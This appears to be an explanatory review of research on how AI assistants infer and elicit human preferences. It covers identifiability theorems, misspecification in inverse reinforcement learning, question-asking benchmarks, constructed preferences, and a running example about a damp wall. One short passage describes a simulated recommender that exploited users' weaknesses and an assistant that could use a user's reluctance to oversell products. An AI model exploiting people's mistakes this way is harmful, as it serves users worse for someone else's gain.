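| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward; reward is −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always picks the worst option | Hates buying the dehumidifier, so she buys it |

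3. **The absurd pairs are among the simplest.** Measure the complexity K of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Take the simplest pair that fits. Applying its planner to its reward gives π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three absurd pairs. Hence

K(absurd pair) ≤ K(simplest pair that fits) + c

where *c* is the length of those few lines.

4. **The true pair is probably more complicated.** It has to record how strong each of her biases is, and this information is not in π. For example, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a true account would have to say by how much. If so, a preference for simple explanations favours the absurd pairs over the true one.

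5. **The opposite of the true pair is about as simple as the true pair.** Define the negative of a planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. A woman who wants a dry wall and goes about it fairly sensibly acts exactly like one who wants a wet wall and is consistently perverse.

The fourth step is the weakest. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that people judge rationality differently across cultures, and even change their own minds about it, but they present it as a conjecture. The fifth step doesn't depend on it. Even if the true pair were the simplest, its opposite would be only a couple of minus signs longer, and no reasonable preference for simplicity could rule out the opposite with confidence. A program's length depends on the programming language, but someone would have to know the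 true pair already to invent a language that made it very short. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either.

More observation can't resolve the ambiguity described by the theorem, because the observer already knows everything the person would ever do, including what A and B do after learning of the leak. The news distinguished A from B only under the assumptions that both value a dry wall, believe what they hear, and choose the option with the highest score. Without these assumptions, an observer could describe B's inaction in all three absurd ways.

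People constantly learn preferences from behaviour, and often agree about the results. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that they must be relying on something besides behaviour and simplicity, not that such learning is impossible.

### How wrong can the assumptions be?

Any assumptions about how people turn desires into choices will be partly wrong, so it matters how wrong they can be and still be useful. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked when an observer with the wrong model of a person would still infer a good enough reward. They counted the inferred reward as good enough if it agreed with the true one about which policies are best or, under a stricter standard, about the ranking of all policies.

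If an observer assumes that people always act optimally and that assumption is even slightly wrong, the observer has no guarantee of identifying the best policies or of ranking all policies correctly. Assuming Boltzmann rationality is much safer, because the observer can still identify the best policies as long as the person chooses the best action more often than any other and takes every other action at least occasionally. To rank all policies correctly, the observer can be wrong only about how erratic the person's choices are.

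This tolerance does not extend to false beliefs. A's best response to the leaking pipe is to call a plumber, but she reliably does something else. A *transition function* gives the chance that each action leads to each outcome. A person with a false belief chooses using one transition function, while an observer that doesn't know about her mistake explains her choices using another. Skalse and Abate found that none of the standard models guarantees the right answer in this case. The same is true if the observer is wrong about how much she discounts the future, which researchers have found hard to measure.

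These results required an exact match. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct transition function does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, contrary to what the two researchers supposed in 2023. The paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale where 0 means they rank all policies identically, 1 means they rank them in opposite order, and about 0.5 means they are unrelated. If the observer's transition function differs even slightly from the person's, no bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed on the distance between the inferred reward and the person's actual reward.

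Their reasoning carries over to the wall. Suppose a buyer thinks a dehumidifier has a 50 per cent chance of working, and the observer assumes that she thinks 51. Consider two possible reward functions:

| | Wall dries | Wall stays wet | Value of buying at 50% | Value of buying at 51% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9 | −1 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Strange | −396 | 404 | 4 | −4 |

At a belief of 50 per cent, buying is worth 4 under both rewards, so we can't tell from her decision to buy which reward she has. At 51 per cent, buying is better than not buying under the ordinary reward but worse under the strange one.

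It is enough only because the strange buyer cares enormously about keeping her wall wet. Skalse and Abate's guarantees have to hold for every possible reward, so a single bizarre one can defeat them, and they acknowledge that ruling out such rewards in advance might rescue some of the results. In this example, if no outcome could be worth more than 10 or less than −10, an error of one percentage point could change the value of buying by at most 0.2. But A gives condensation an 80 per cent chance when the truth is zero, and an error of 80 points could change the value by as much as 16. Sensible limits on what people might want therefore protect an observer who slightly misjudges their beliefs, but not one who overlooks a false belief as large as A's.

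Experimental results are more encouraging than the worst case. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Chan and colleagues, who tried many models of human bias. They found that wrong models could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrank as the models improved. Better models of human psychology are therefore worth having, even though they don't guarantee accurate inferences.

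### Modest assumptions about what people want

Armstrong and Mindermann respond to their theorem by adding *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives examples of such assumptions, including that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, that this is not a good thing, and that moral values matter more than tastes.

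Fairly weak assumptions rule out the absurd pairs. If people generally do better than chance at getting what they want, the woman doesn't secretly want a wet wall. If people mostly care about outcomes rather than the act of buying things, she doesn't love dehumidifiers for their own sake. An assistant built on a language model has presumably learned many such assumptions from human writing, so it is unlikely to make these mistakes.

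Telling A from B requires much finer assumptions, because both are ordinary people with ordinary wishes. The assistant would need to know how often people misjudge damp, how often they dread a neighbour, and how often the dread causes the misjudgement. Gorman and Armstrong think writing a full list of normative assumptions by hand would be prohibitively complex.

Researchers can try to learn the assumptions from data instead. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a model on examples of behaviour for which the true reward is already known. The model learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour, so nobody has to describe how people make mistakes. It came close to the best possible score on an existing test with flawed behaviour, and in simulated robot tasks it inferred goals from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as the demonstrations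 allowed. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the known rewards provide information that can't be obtained from behaviour alone.

The method works only if the people it later observes behave like those in the training examples. It also needs training examples from people whose goals are already known. Researchers can create these by telling volunteers to steer a robot arm to a certain point, but they can't assign a private motive, such as dread of a neighbour. Examples of private motives would have to come from people's own accounts, which are least reliable where the motive is hidden.

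Learning about people's mistakes, unlike learning about their preferences, also creates a risk of exploiting them. In a simulation by Gorman and Armstrong, a video recommender given information only about users' weaknesses got them to finish as many videos as one given information only about their preferences, but served them worse. Similarly, a shop's assistant that learned why B avoids plumbers could use this to sell her many dehumidifiers.

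### Measuring beliefs separately

An observer who knew what a person believed could infer more from her choices about what she wanted. Economists have also reasoned in reverse, inferring beliefs from choices when they know what people want. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues. The researchers could safely assume that a server wants to win the game, so they treated the reward as known and used the direction of each serve to infer what the players believed about their chances.

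For the damp wall, the assistant would first need to know what the buyer believes. It could ask her how likely she thinks a leak is, though asking has its usual difficulties. Suppose B answers truthfully that condensation is only 20 per cent likely. If she cared only about money, the plumber would score 6 and the dehumidifier 1. Since she bought the dehumidifier, something about calling a plumber must lower its score for her by more than 5. The assistant now knows that she has another reason and roughly how much it matters to her, but not that it involves the neighbour.

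Asking A the same question reveals nothing of the kind. She answers that condensation is 80 per cent likely, which fully explains her purchase. But it would do so equally well if she also dreaded the neighbour, as the woman selling her flat does. A false belief can hide a reluctance that has not yet affected what she does.

This approach also depends on knowing the other numbers. The figure of 5 assumes that a dry wall is worth 10 to B. If it were worth only 4, the plumber would score 1.2 and the dehumidifier −0.2, and she would have a different reason for each choice. In practice the assistant would have to estimate the other numbers together, with only the measured belief held fixed.

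### Changing what the person believes

Giving the person new information and watching what she did next separated A from B. Rawat and Rust cite a related theorem by Cao and colleagues (2021), which shows that an observer can work out a person's rewards up to a constant by watching her in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects. The theorem assumes that she understands how both environments work and that the observer has the right model of how she chooses. If somebody mended the pipe without telling her, she would go on choosing as before, because her beliefs about it would not have changed.

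Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which opposite desires and opposite beliefs lead to the same choice. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob bets very confidently, and she calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the odds that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to him, wants to flatter him by losing, and has concluded from his manner that he holds the winning cards. If she saw that Bob had the weaker hand, she would call if she wanted his money and fold if she wanted him to win. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that seeing what she does then would reveal her motive in practice, but only because we already assume so much about how people behave.

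The method also has a practical limit, because an honest assistant can only give information it has good reason to think true. The news of a leak happened to distinguish A from B. If the damp had been condensation, both would have learned the truth and bought the dehumidifier, which would have scored 9 for each. B's reluctance would have stayed hidden, though it would have done no harm.

She also has to believe what she hears. Suppose A is told about the leak but only half accepts it, so her probability of condensation falls from 80 to 50 per cent. The dehumidifier now scores 4 and the plumber 3, and she still buys the dehumidifier. An assistant that assumed she was convinced would wrongly conclude that she disliked using plumbers. The risk of this mistake is greater with the woman selling her flat, because her wish to avoid her neighbour gives her a motive to doubt the news. If she hears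 about the leak and does not call anyone, she may not believe it, or she may believe it and not want the quarrel.

To tell these apart, the assistant could change her options as well as her beliefs. It might mention that the building's managing agent can arrange the repair and deal with the neighbour, so she wouldn't have to speak to him. This removes the 12-point penalty. If she accepts that there is a leak, the repair now scores 8 and she will probably book it. If she orders the dehumidifier anyway, she probably still thinks the problem is condensation.

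## How much can an assistant learn by asking questions?

An assistant can ask the woman questions instead of inferring everything from what she does. It may learn more from one good question than from months of watching what she buys, and she can answer before she has spent anything. But every question takes up her time, and many of the answers would not change what the assistant does.

### What a question is worth

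Suppose the assistant thinks her damp is 70 per cent likely to be condensation and 30 per cent likely to be a leak. The right help is worth 10 to her, the wrong help is worth nothing, and the effort of answering a question subtracts 1. If the assistant acts now, it recommends a dehumidifier, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. If it asks a question first and her answer settles the cause, she gets the right help, for a total of 10 − 1 = 9. If she can't answer, it still recommends the dehumidifier, for an average of 7 − 1 = 6. Asking is therefore worthwhile if there is more than a one in three chance that she can answer.

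Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question in the same way, before subtracting its cost:

value = expected result of the best action after the answer − expected result of the best action now

For the question that settles the cause, this is 10 − 7 = 3. Most questions leave some doubt. Suppose a patch caused by a leak stays wet in warm, dry weather 90 per cent of the time, and one caused by condensation does so 20 per cent of the time. If the woman says hers stays wet, the probability of a leak rises from 30 to 66 per cent and the assistant sends for a plumber. If she says it dries out, the assistant recommends the dehumidifier. The assistant then gives the right help 83 per cent of the time, so the result is 8.3 − 1 = 7.3, only slightly better than not asking.

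A question is worthless if the assistant would do the same thing whatever the user said. If one answer would lower the probability of condensation to 60 per cent and the other would raise it to 80, she gets the dehumidifier in both cases and is 1 worse off for being asked. If the assistant is already more than 90 per cent sure of the cause, even a perfect question would leave her worse off on average. Not asking is then sensible on average, but anyone whose wall is the exception gets the wrong help.

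The calculation also holds only if the assistant has thought of the leak. If it hasn't, it gives condensation a probability of 100 per cent, values acting now at 10 and gives any question about the cause a negative value.

### Letting a language model run the interview

A language model can choose questions without anyone writing down probabilities for everything a user might want, which few people could do. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) call their method *generative active task elicitation*, or GATE. They gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the conversation so far, and told it to ask something informative but easy to answer. GPT-4 did not calculate the value of any question. In one version it invented examples for the user to judge, in another it asked yes-or-no questions, and in a third it asked open questions, such as what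 the user's hobbies were and why they enjoyed them.

The researchers tried this on three subjects: which news articles a person would like, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses are valid. Each of 388 people used one method on one subject for up to five minutes, then judged a fixed set of test cases (16 articles, 28 thefts or 54 addresses). GPT-4 read what the person had written and estimated the probability of each judgement. A method scored well if these estimates were much better than those GPT-4 made before reading what the person wrote, and if they improved quickly.

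For comparison, some participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. Others, for news only, labelled real articles that a program had picked at random or for variety. Open questions did better than all these alternatives for news, better than written paragraphs for email addresses, and about as well as paragraphs for the stolen bread. For email addresses, though, only the version with invented examples did significantly better than learning nothing about the person. Each combination of subject and method had only 20 to 30 participants.

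People generally found answering questions less mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, especially when they only had to judge examples or say yes or no. They also said the questions raised considerations they had not anticipated. This is an advantage over asking for a better prompt, because people can't write down a goal they have forgotten.

GATE gives the model the whole conversation for each prediction. CLIPR, the system in Hyk and Saisubramanian's *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), instead turns the answers into a short list of written rules. It starts with sample requests and the possible ways of meeting them, then asks about differences between the options that the conversation has not yet settled. If the available drinks are iced tea, water and hot coffee, it asks about temperature. This approach comes closer to the calculation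 above than GATE does, because the answer is likely to affect what the system chooses.

Averaged over several language models, CLIPR chose the preferred action 83 per cent of the time on one set of household tasks, compared with 64 per cent for GATE. On two other sets, CLIPR scored 48 per cent to GATE's 34, and 67 per cent to GATE's 60. CLIPR had somewhat of an advantage in this comparison, because it also learns afterwards whether its decisions were right and can ask again if its accuracy drops. One benefit of written rules is that the user can read and correct them. In an excerpt from the 30-person user study, a participant says to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, and the system writes down "Avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch". A user who eats lunch at noon would want to correct this rule, because it excludes caffeine before 2 pm.

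### When asking makes the answer worse

Models that can ask good questions do not always do so. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models from 2024 and 2025 on ten sets of problems in mathematics, science, logic and social reasoning. A simulated user had hidden preferences about how the model should explain its answer, such as how much jargon to use or how much reassurance to give. The model could ask up to five questions, which the user answered truthfully without volunteering anything. Each preference had a weight, and a language model graded how well the explanation met it.

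Each model also answered the same problems in two other conditions, once knowing nothing about the user and once with the full list of preferences. The score shows how much of the gap between these two the questions closed:

score = 100 × (after asking − knowing nothing) / (knowing everything − knowing nothing)

If the generic answer earns a grade of 3.0, the fully informed answer 4.0 and the answer after questions 2.9, the score is −10. Across the 210 pairings of a model with a set of problems, scores ranged from −50 to 40, and 61 of them (29 per cent) were negative. In those pairings, the generic answer served users better on average than the answer after questions. Each score averages a thousand scenarios, so the share of individual conversations that went badly could be higher or lower than 29 per cent, although the paper's abstract describes the figure as a share of attempts at personalisation.

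The models asked only about one and a half questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better. However, when models had to ask two, four or eight questions, asking more improved results on social problems but worsened them in mathematics and science. Using the answers was also difficult. The models solved 65.2 per cent of the problems when they knew nothing about the user, 61.8 per cent when they were given the user's preferences, and 60.1 per cent when they had to ask for them. Trying to satisfy the preferences while solving the problem therefore caused more of the loss than having to ask.

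The order of questions also matters. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song et al., 2025) describes a simulated user who wants restaurants in Mumbai and avoids spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then fine or casual dining, then dietary restrictions, and learned the preference after three questions. Qwen2.5-7B asked about cuisine, then regions of India, then dishes from the region the user had named, then festivals, and asked about dietary restrictions only in its fifth question. It got stuck on a narrow topic because each question followed naturally from the previous answer.

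This benchmark covers the game of Twenty Questions, personal advice and summaries written to a reader's taste. Success rates ranged from 32 to 98 per cent, depending on the task, the topic and the number of hidden preferences. In the advice task, satisfying three preferences was generally harder than satisfying one. The four models were small even for 2025, so the low figures are weak evidence about current assistants. But the scoring was generous, because the model did not have to decide when it had learned enough, as an assistant talking to a real person must. After every question the model drafted an answer, a judge checked it against the hidden preferences, and the conversation ended in success as soon as a draft passed.

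### Training a model to ask

The best evidence that models can learn to ask better questions comes from Pranav and colleagues, who studied image generation. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, split them into facts, hid up to 15 and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. A simulated user who knew the full description answered questions without volunteering anything. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the share of hidden facts that ended up in its final description.

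With a patient user and one question for each hidden detail, training raised the share of details recovered from 27.7 to 78.2 per cent. Without any questions, the trained and untrained models recovered about the same share, 13.6 and 14.8 per cent, so the gain came from better questions rather than better guesses. Training did not teach the model when to stop asking, and when it decided for itself, it asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

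The researchers then tested 76 people. Each participant looked at a picture, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. They answered an average of 2.81 questions per picture with the trained model and 4.90 with the untrained one. With the trained model, they also got images closer to the original and finished about a minute and a half sooner. However, the questions and answers were longer, and the average exchange grew from 195 to 267 words. Counting questions alone therefore exaggerates how much effort the training saved.

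The gain in quality was also modest. An image-comparison model scored similarity to the original, with 1 meaning that it treated the two images as identical. Questions from the trained model raised the score by 0.016, compared with 0.0085 for the untrained one. Participants' first requests already had a median length of 74 words, far more than most people write, so there may have been less left to find out. Still, participants had left out things that mattered, even though they could see the picture.

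### Predicting answers to questions nobody asked

An assistant can ask fewer questions if it learns which preferences tend to go together. *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li et al., 2026) presents a system called Pep, which first learns these patterns from the complete preferences of many earlier users. It then asks a new user a few questions, works out which earlier users she resembles, and fills in the rest of her preferences from theirs.

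One version of Pep assumes that users fall into a number of types. Suppose 60 per cent of people who ask about damp are "fixers" and 40 per cent are "learners". Among fixers, 90 per cent want a short answer and 20 per cent want the causes explained. Among learners, the figures are 20 and 90 per cent. Before asking anything, the assistant gives a 48 per cent chance that a user wants the causes. If she then says she wants a short answer, Bayes' rule gives

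P(fixer | short) = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.87

P(causes | short) ≈ 0.87 × 0.2 + 0.13 × 0.9 ≈ 0.29

The assistant is now much more confident that she doesn't want the causes, though it never asked about them. Pep uses similar reasoning to choose its next question. It favors either a question whose answer would reveal the most about the user's type or one whose answer is most uncertain.

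Bose and colleagues tested Pep on four of the PrefDisco problem sets, with five questions per user. Pep, which has about 10,000 parameters, closed 80.8 per cent of the gap between a generic answer and a fully informed one, compared with 68.5 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter language model trained by reinforcement learning. According to the abstract, Pep needed three to five times fewer interactions, although the detailed results range from 2.5 times fewer in mathematics to more than 15 times fewer on social and commonsense questions. On the mathematics problems, the language model had learned to ask everybody the same questions, whatever they answered.

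In the same table, an assistant that asked nothing and assumed that every user had the average preferences for the task closed 72 to 82 per cent of the gap, or 75.5 on average. It beat the trained language model, and Pep scored only about five points higher with five questions. Most of Pep's success therefore comes from knowing what people usually want. Pep also did only slightly better than random questioning. Its five questions closed 24 per cent of the distance between the average-preferences score and a perfect one, while five random questions closed 21 per cent.

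This is good news for the typical user, but less so for someone with an unusual combination of preferences. In the damp example, 29 per cent of the people who want a short answer also want the causes explained, and an assistant that assumes the most likely preference will leave the causes out for all of them. The woman with the leaking pipe could well be one of them, since a line about causes might save her from buying the dehumidifier. The experiment can't show how badly Pep serves the most unusual users, because it excluded any preference that three or fewer users held.

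### Who loses when the assistant does not ask

Park, Donahue and Raghavan, in *When to Ask a Question*, study this problem with a deliberately simple model. A user has *n* yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes, but departs from the group's taste on each preference with probability *p*. The assistant knows these proportions. It asks about *k* preferences and guesses the rest, and if it guesses *B* of them wrongly, the user's score is

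U = n − k − B

so a question costs as much as a mistake.

Imagine an assistant planning a holiday with ten choices, each between something expensive and something cheap. Nine travellers in ten come from a group that prefers the expensive option, one in ten from a group that prefers the cheap one, and everybody departs from type on a tenth of the choices. If the assistant asks nothing and books the expensive option throughout, the big spenders get one choice wrong on average and score 9. The thrifty travellers get nine wrong and score 1. The average is

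0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2

If a single answer revealed the traveller's group with certainty, the assistant would guess the other nine choices and get 0.9 of them wrong on average, so everybody would score 10 − 1 − 0.9 = 8.1. That is slightly below the average of 8.2 without asking, so an assistant that maximises the average should not ask. Not asking gains each big spender 0.9 points and loses each thrifty traveller 7.1, but there are nine times as many big spenders. In practice one answer reveals less, which further weakens the case for asking.

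An assistant could instead give extra weight to people who do badly. Park and colleagues represent this weight by a number γ, where 0 means maximising the plain average and higher values mean caring more about low scores. They tested this on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, treating each person's top two as liked and the rest as not liked. In this test, each question counted as only 0.3 of a mistake. Asking four questions was best for the plain average, nine was best with γ at 5, and all ten with γ at 10.

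Concern for the worst-off does not always favour more questions, though. In the original model, someone for whom every guess is wrong scores zero however many questions the assistant asks, because the burden of each question exactly cancels the benefit of preventing a mistake. An assistant that cares only about that person therefore has no reason to ask. In the sushi data, such a person gains 0.7 from each question. Whether fairness calls for more questions therefore depends on how burdensome they are. The model assumes the burden is the same for everyone, but it surely varies, since answering is harder for someone typing on a phone in a second language than for someone at a desk.

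### One word in the doctor's surgery

How an assistant words a question may matter as much as whether it asks. Medical textbooks recommend that doctors check for further problems by asking "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care* (Heritage, Robinson and colleagues, 2007) compared this with the same question using "something else" instead of "anything else".

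Twenty family doctors in Los Angeles County and a town in Pennsylvania took part, with 224 patients who had come about an acute condition. Patients listed their concerns in a survey before the visit, and cameras recorded the visit itself. Each doctor first saw four patients in the usual way. The researchers then randomly assigned the doctor one of the two wordings to use with later patients, once those patients had presented their main concern.

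In a trial that varied one word in a doctor's question, 90 per cent of patients who had listed more than one concern said yes when asked about "something else", compared with 53 per cent when asked about "anything else". Asking about "something else" eliminated 78 per cent of unmet concerns, meaning those that patients had listed but the visit did not address. The effect of "anything else" was not distinguishable from that of usual practice. Neither question made visits longer. *Changing one word in a question from the doctor can dramatically reduce ...*, a summary of the trial, reports that 37 per cent of patients with more than one concern had some unmet in ordinary visits. A 78 per cent cut would reduce that to about 8 per cent.

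The explanation is that "any" usually belongs in negative sentences ("I don't have any pain") and "some" in positive ones ("I have some pain"), so a doctor who asks "anything else?" hints that they expect a no. If patients already worry about taking up too much time, a slight hint may be enough to silence them.

*Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns* (Leydon, Stuart and colleagues, 2018), a British study on which Heritage also worked, did not find the same effect. It used recordings of 320 patients seeing 21 doctors. Some doctors asked whether there were "any other concerns", some asked about "some other concerns", and others consulted as usual. The wording made no apparent difference to how many concerns patients raised. But there was almost no room for improvement, because only nine of 252 patients left without mentioning everything they had planned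 to. When doctors had no instructions, about half the patients brought up a further issue or mentioned a list without being asked. "Are there some other concerns?" is also a stranger question than "is there something else?".

Leydon and colleagues suggest that timing may matter more than the choice of word. Without instruction, the doctors tended to ask about other concerns late in the visit, when there was little time to deal with the answers. An assistant would make the same mistake if it booked a decorator before asking whether the user had other concerns.

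Both trials counted concerns that patients were ready to write on a form. Barry and colleagues learned subtler things by asking patients whether there was anything they did not want the doctor to do. That question contains the discouraging word "anything", but it specifies a kind of answer that patients might not expect a doctor to want. Similarly, the woman might mention her sale if asked "Is there something else I should know?", but she almost certainly would if asked "Is there a date you need the wall dry by?"

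### Answers the user does not have

In most of these tests, the user already knows the answers. The simulated users in PrefDisco, in Pep's experiments and in the Mumbai conversations have fixed preferences and report them truthfully. Park and colleagues assume that users know their own preferences, and Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences stay stable. Pranav and colleagues used real people, who could see the target picture throughout. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary requests often come from people whose preferences are still uncertain or changing.

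GATE's participants had no such target, but the test checked only whether GPT-4 could predict their later judgements. Someone who wrongly thinks an email address can't contain a plus sign will say so in both the interview and the test, and the model will be scored as correct for predicting the mistaken answer. That scoring makes sense if the aim is to find out what a person believes, perhaps in order to teach them, but an assistant that acted on the answer would reject valid addresses.

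Bose and colleagues begin their paper with a pregnant woman who asks an assistant what to take for a headache. She can't tell it to avoid ibuprofen, because she doesn't know that the drug could harm the fetus. But she does know that she is pregnant, so an assistant that asks about her circumstances and supplies the medical knowledge itself can give her safe advice, even though she has no preference about ibuprofen.

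The same approach works for part of the damp problem. If the assistant asks what is causing the damp, the woman will say condensation, whether or not there is a leak. If it accepts her answer, it will think it has achieved a result of 9, but it will recommend the dehumidifier every time and average 6, the same as if she had been unable to answer. It does better to ask whether the patch stays wet in dry weather, which she can check. But if it asks how much noise she would put up with to have the wall dry by spring, she may not have a preference until she tries to answer.

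## What if the user has not yet formed a preference?

Suppose the assistant does ask the woman how much noise she would put up with to have the wall dry by spring. She has never lived with a dehumidifier. She will probably answer anyway, but she may be making the answer up on the spot, and different wording might have led her to a different answer. Psychologists call a preference *constructed* when a person forms it while choosing or talking instead of retrieving it from memory.

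Baruch Fischhoff argued in 1991 that people often have not yet formed a preference when they are asked for one. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, attribute this to people's limited capacity to process information. Consumers often have no well-defined preference, so they build one using whatever strategy suits the task. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, a review from the mid-1990s, illustrates the idea with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them.

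### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Slovic and his colleague Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of the best-known experiments on this in a Las Vegas casino. They offered gamblers pairs of bets such as these, with chips worth 25 cents each:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips | +9 chips |
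| Long shot | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips | +9 chips |

Each gambler first chose between a safe bet and a long shot, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. About half chose the safe bet, but 87 per cent of those who did put a higher price on the long shot.

Anyone who consistently prefers one bet but puts a higher price on another can lose money indefinitely. Suppose a gambler prefers a safe bet to a long shot, but values the safe bet at 8 chips and the long shot at 11. Someone could sell her the long shot for 11 chips, let her swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for 8. She now has no bet and three fewer chips, and the cycle can start again. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that some people would keep paying in this way.

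According to Slovic, people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. When they choose between bets, they focus more on the probabilities. A later experiment supports this explanation, as the rate of preference reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent when the prizes were things not measured in money, such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners.

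The economists David Grether and Plott tried to discredit the finding by using better incentives and controls, but they still found the reversals. Later researchers eliminated them in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

The two bets are worth exactly the same on average, so a small difference in method could change which one people favor. The experiment doesn't show that people have no preferences. Slovic applies the idea to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as choosing between jobs, homes or surgical treatments. The woman wants a dry wall, but she has probably never had to weigh a month of humming against a three-week delay.

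If the user's answer depends partly on the question, the assistant can't treat asking as a neutral measurement. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) compare eliciting preferences to architecture and call for a "building code", a set of standards for helping people build preferences well.

### Becoming aware of a new possibility

A person can also form a preference because she learns of something she had never considered. Ordinary updating on evidence doesn't cover this, because Bayes' rule can't add a possibility to her list or raise a probability that starts at zero.

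Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, model how the list itself grows. The woman might discover a new action (the managing agent can arrange repairs), a new outcome (a surveyor finds the damp and her buyer pulls out), or a new link between a known action and a known outcome (the wall can still be wet after she runs a dehumidifier). Karni and Vierø point out that a new link shows her that something she had treated as impossible is possible.

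Their rule is that the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities. If *p* is her probability before the discovery and *p′* her probability after it, then for any two old possibilities *a* and *b*,

p′(a) / p′(b) = p(a) / p(b)

Suppose she thinks the damp is 70 per cent likely to be condensation and 30 per cent likely to be rising from the ground. She then learns that pipes inside walls can leak, and gives that a 40 per cent probability. The other two fall to 42 and 18 per cent, still in the ratio of seven to three. The rule doesn't determine the 40 per cent, so the assistant can't use it to predict how seriously she will take the news. In a later version by Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), a discovery can also rule out possibilities that she used to take seriously.

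Her choices are even harder to predict. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, a comment on the theory, Chambers and Hayashi (2018) prove that when someone discovers new outcomes, the theory allows her preferences among her available actions to reverse in any way. This is true even if an observer knows exactly how she ranks the outcomes. An assistant that had learned her tastes perfectly would therefore have to ask again after telling her about the surveyor.

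### Questions, examples and explanations

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) applies these ideas to shopping with an AI assistant. In one example, someone buying hiking boots for the first time can give his size and budget, but he has never heard of lug depth, which affects what ground the boots can safely cross. Asking him what lug depth he wants is useless until somebody explains what it is.

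Their model, CoPref, sorts the features of a product into three kinds, using a distinction from the economics of information. For a dehumidifier, they might be:

| Kind of feature | Example | What lets the user form a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Price | A question is enough |
| Experience | Noise | Examples, such as hearing two machines |
| Credence | Type of drying mechanism | An explanation of how the types differ |

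An example or an explanation also works for a search feature, but a question works only for search features. If F is the set of all features that matter and Sₜ is the set on which the user has formed a preference by turn *t*, then

Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ ∪ {features the assistant raises at turn t in a way that suits their kind}

In most earlier tests, users know all their preferences from the start (Sₜ equals F), so an assistant can do well simply by asking a lot of questions.

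Saracay and colleagues checked the three kinds with 25 people, mostly young, who imagined they were buying a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could answer a question, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once, and 44 per cent asked for both examples and explanations. People stated a preference in 85 per cent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 per cent after reading an explanation. No feature except gender was of the same kind for everybody, so an assistant can't rely on a fixed list of what needs explaining.

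The researchers counted any written answer as a preference, even if the person had no strong feeling about it. They didn't check whether people would give the same answer a week later, or would have answered differently after seeing different sweaters. They also didn't include a comparison group of people who had to answer without help, some of whom might have been able to. Yet they counted it as a failure when someone looked at the examples and decided that shoulder style didn't matter, although that is also useful to learn about one's own preferences.

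### How assistants do with users who are still learning

To test assistants, Saracay and colleagues built CoShop, a benchmark with 300 simulated users shopping for clothes, films or books. Each is based on a real customer, and the target is the last item that customer bought or rated highly. The assistant talks to the user for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The user then picks one, judging only by the features on which it has formed a preference. The assistant succeeds if the user picks the target:

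| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3 per cent of the time when given the user's full preferences at the start, but averaged only 27.6 per cent when it had to learn them through conversation. The drop reflects two difficulties, that these users have said too little and that they can't yet say more. GPT-5.2's results help to separate the two. It scored 57.0 per cent when questions alone could bring out every preference, and 27.7 per cent when some features needed examples or explanations.

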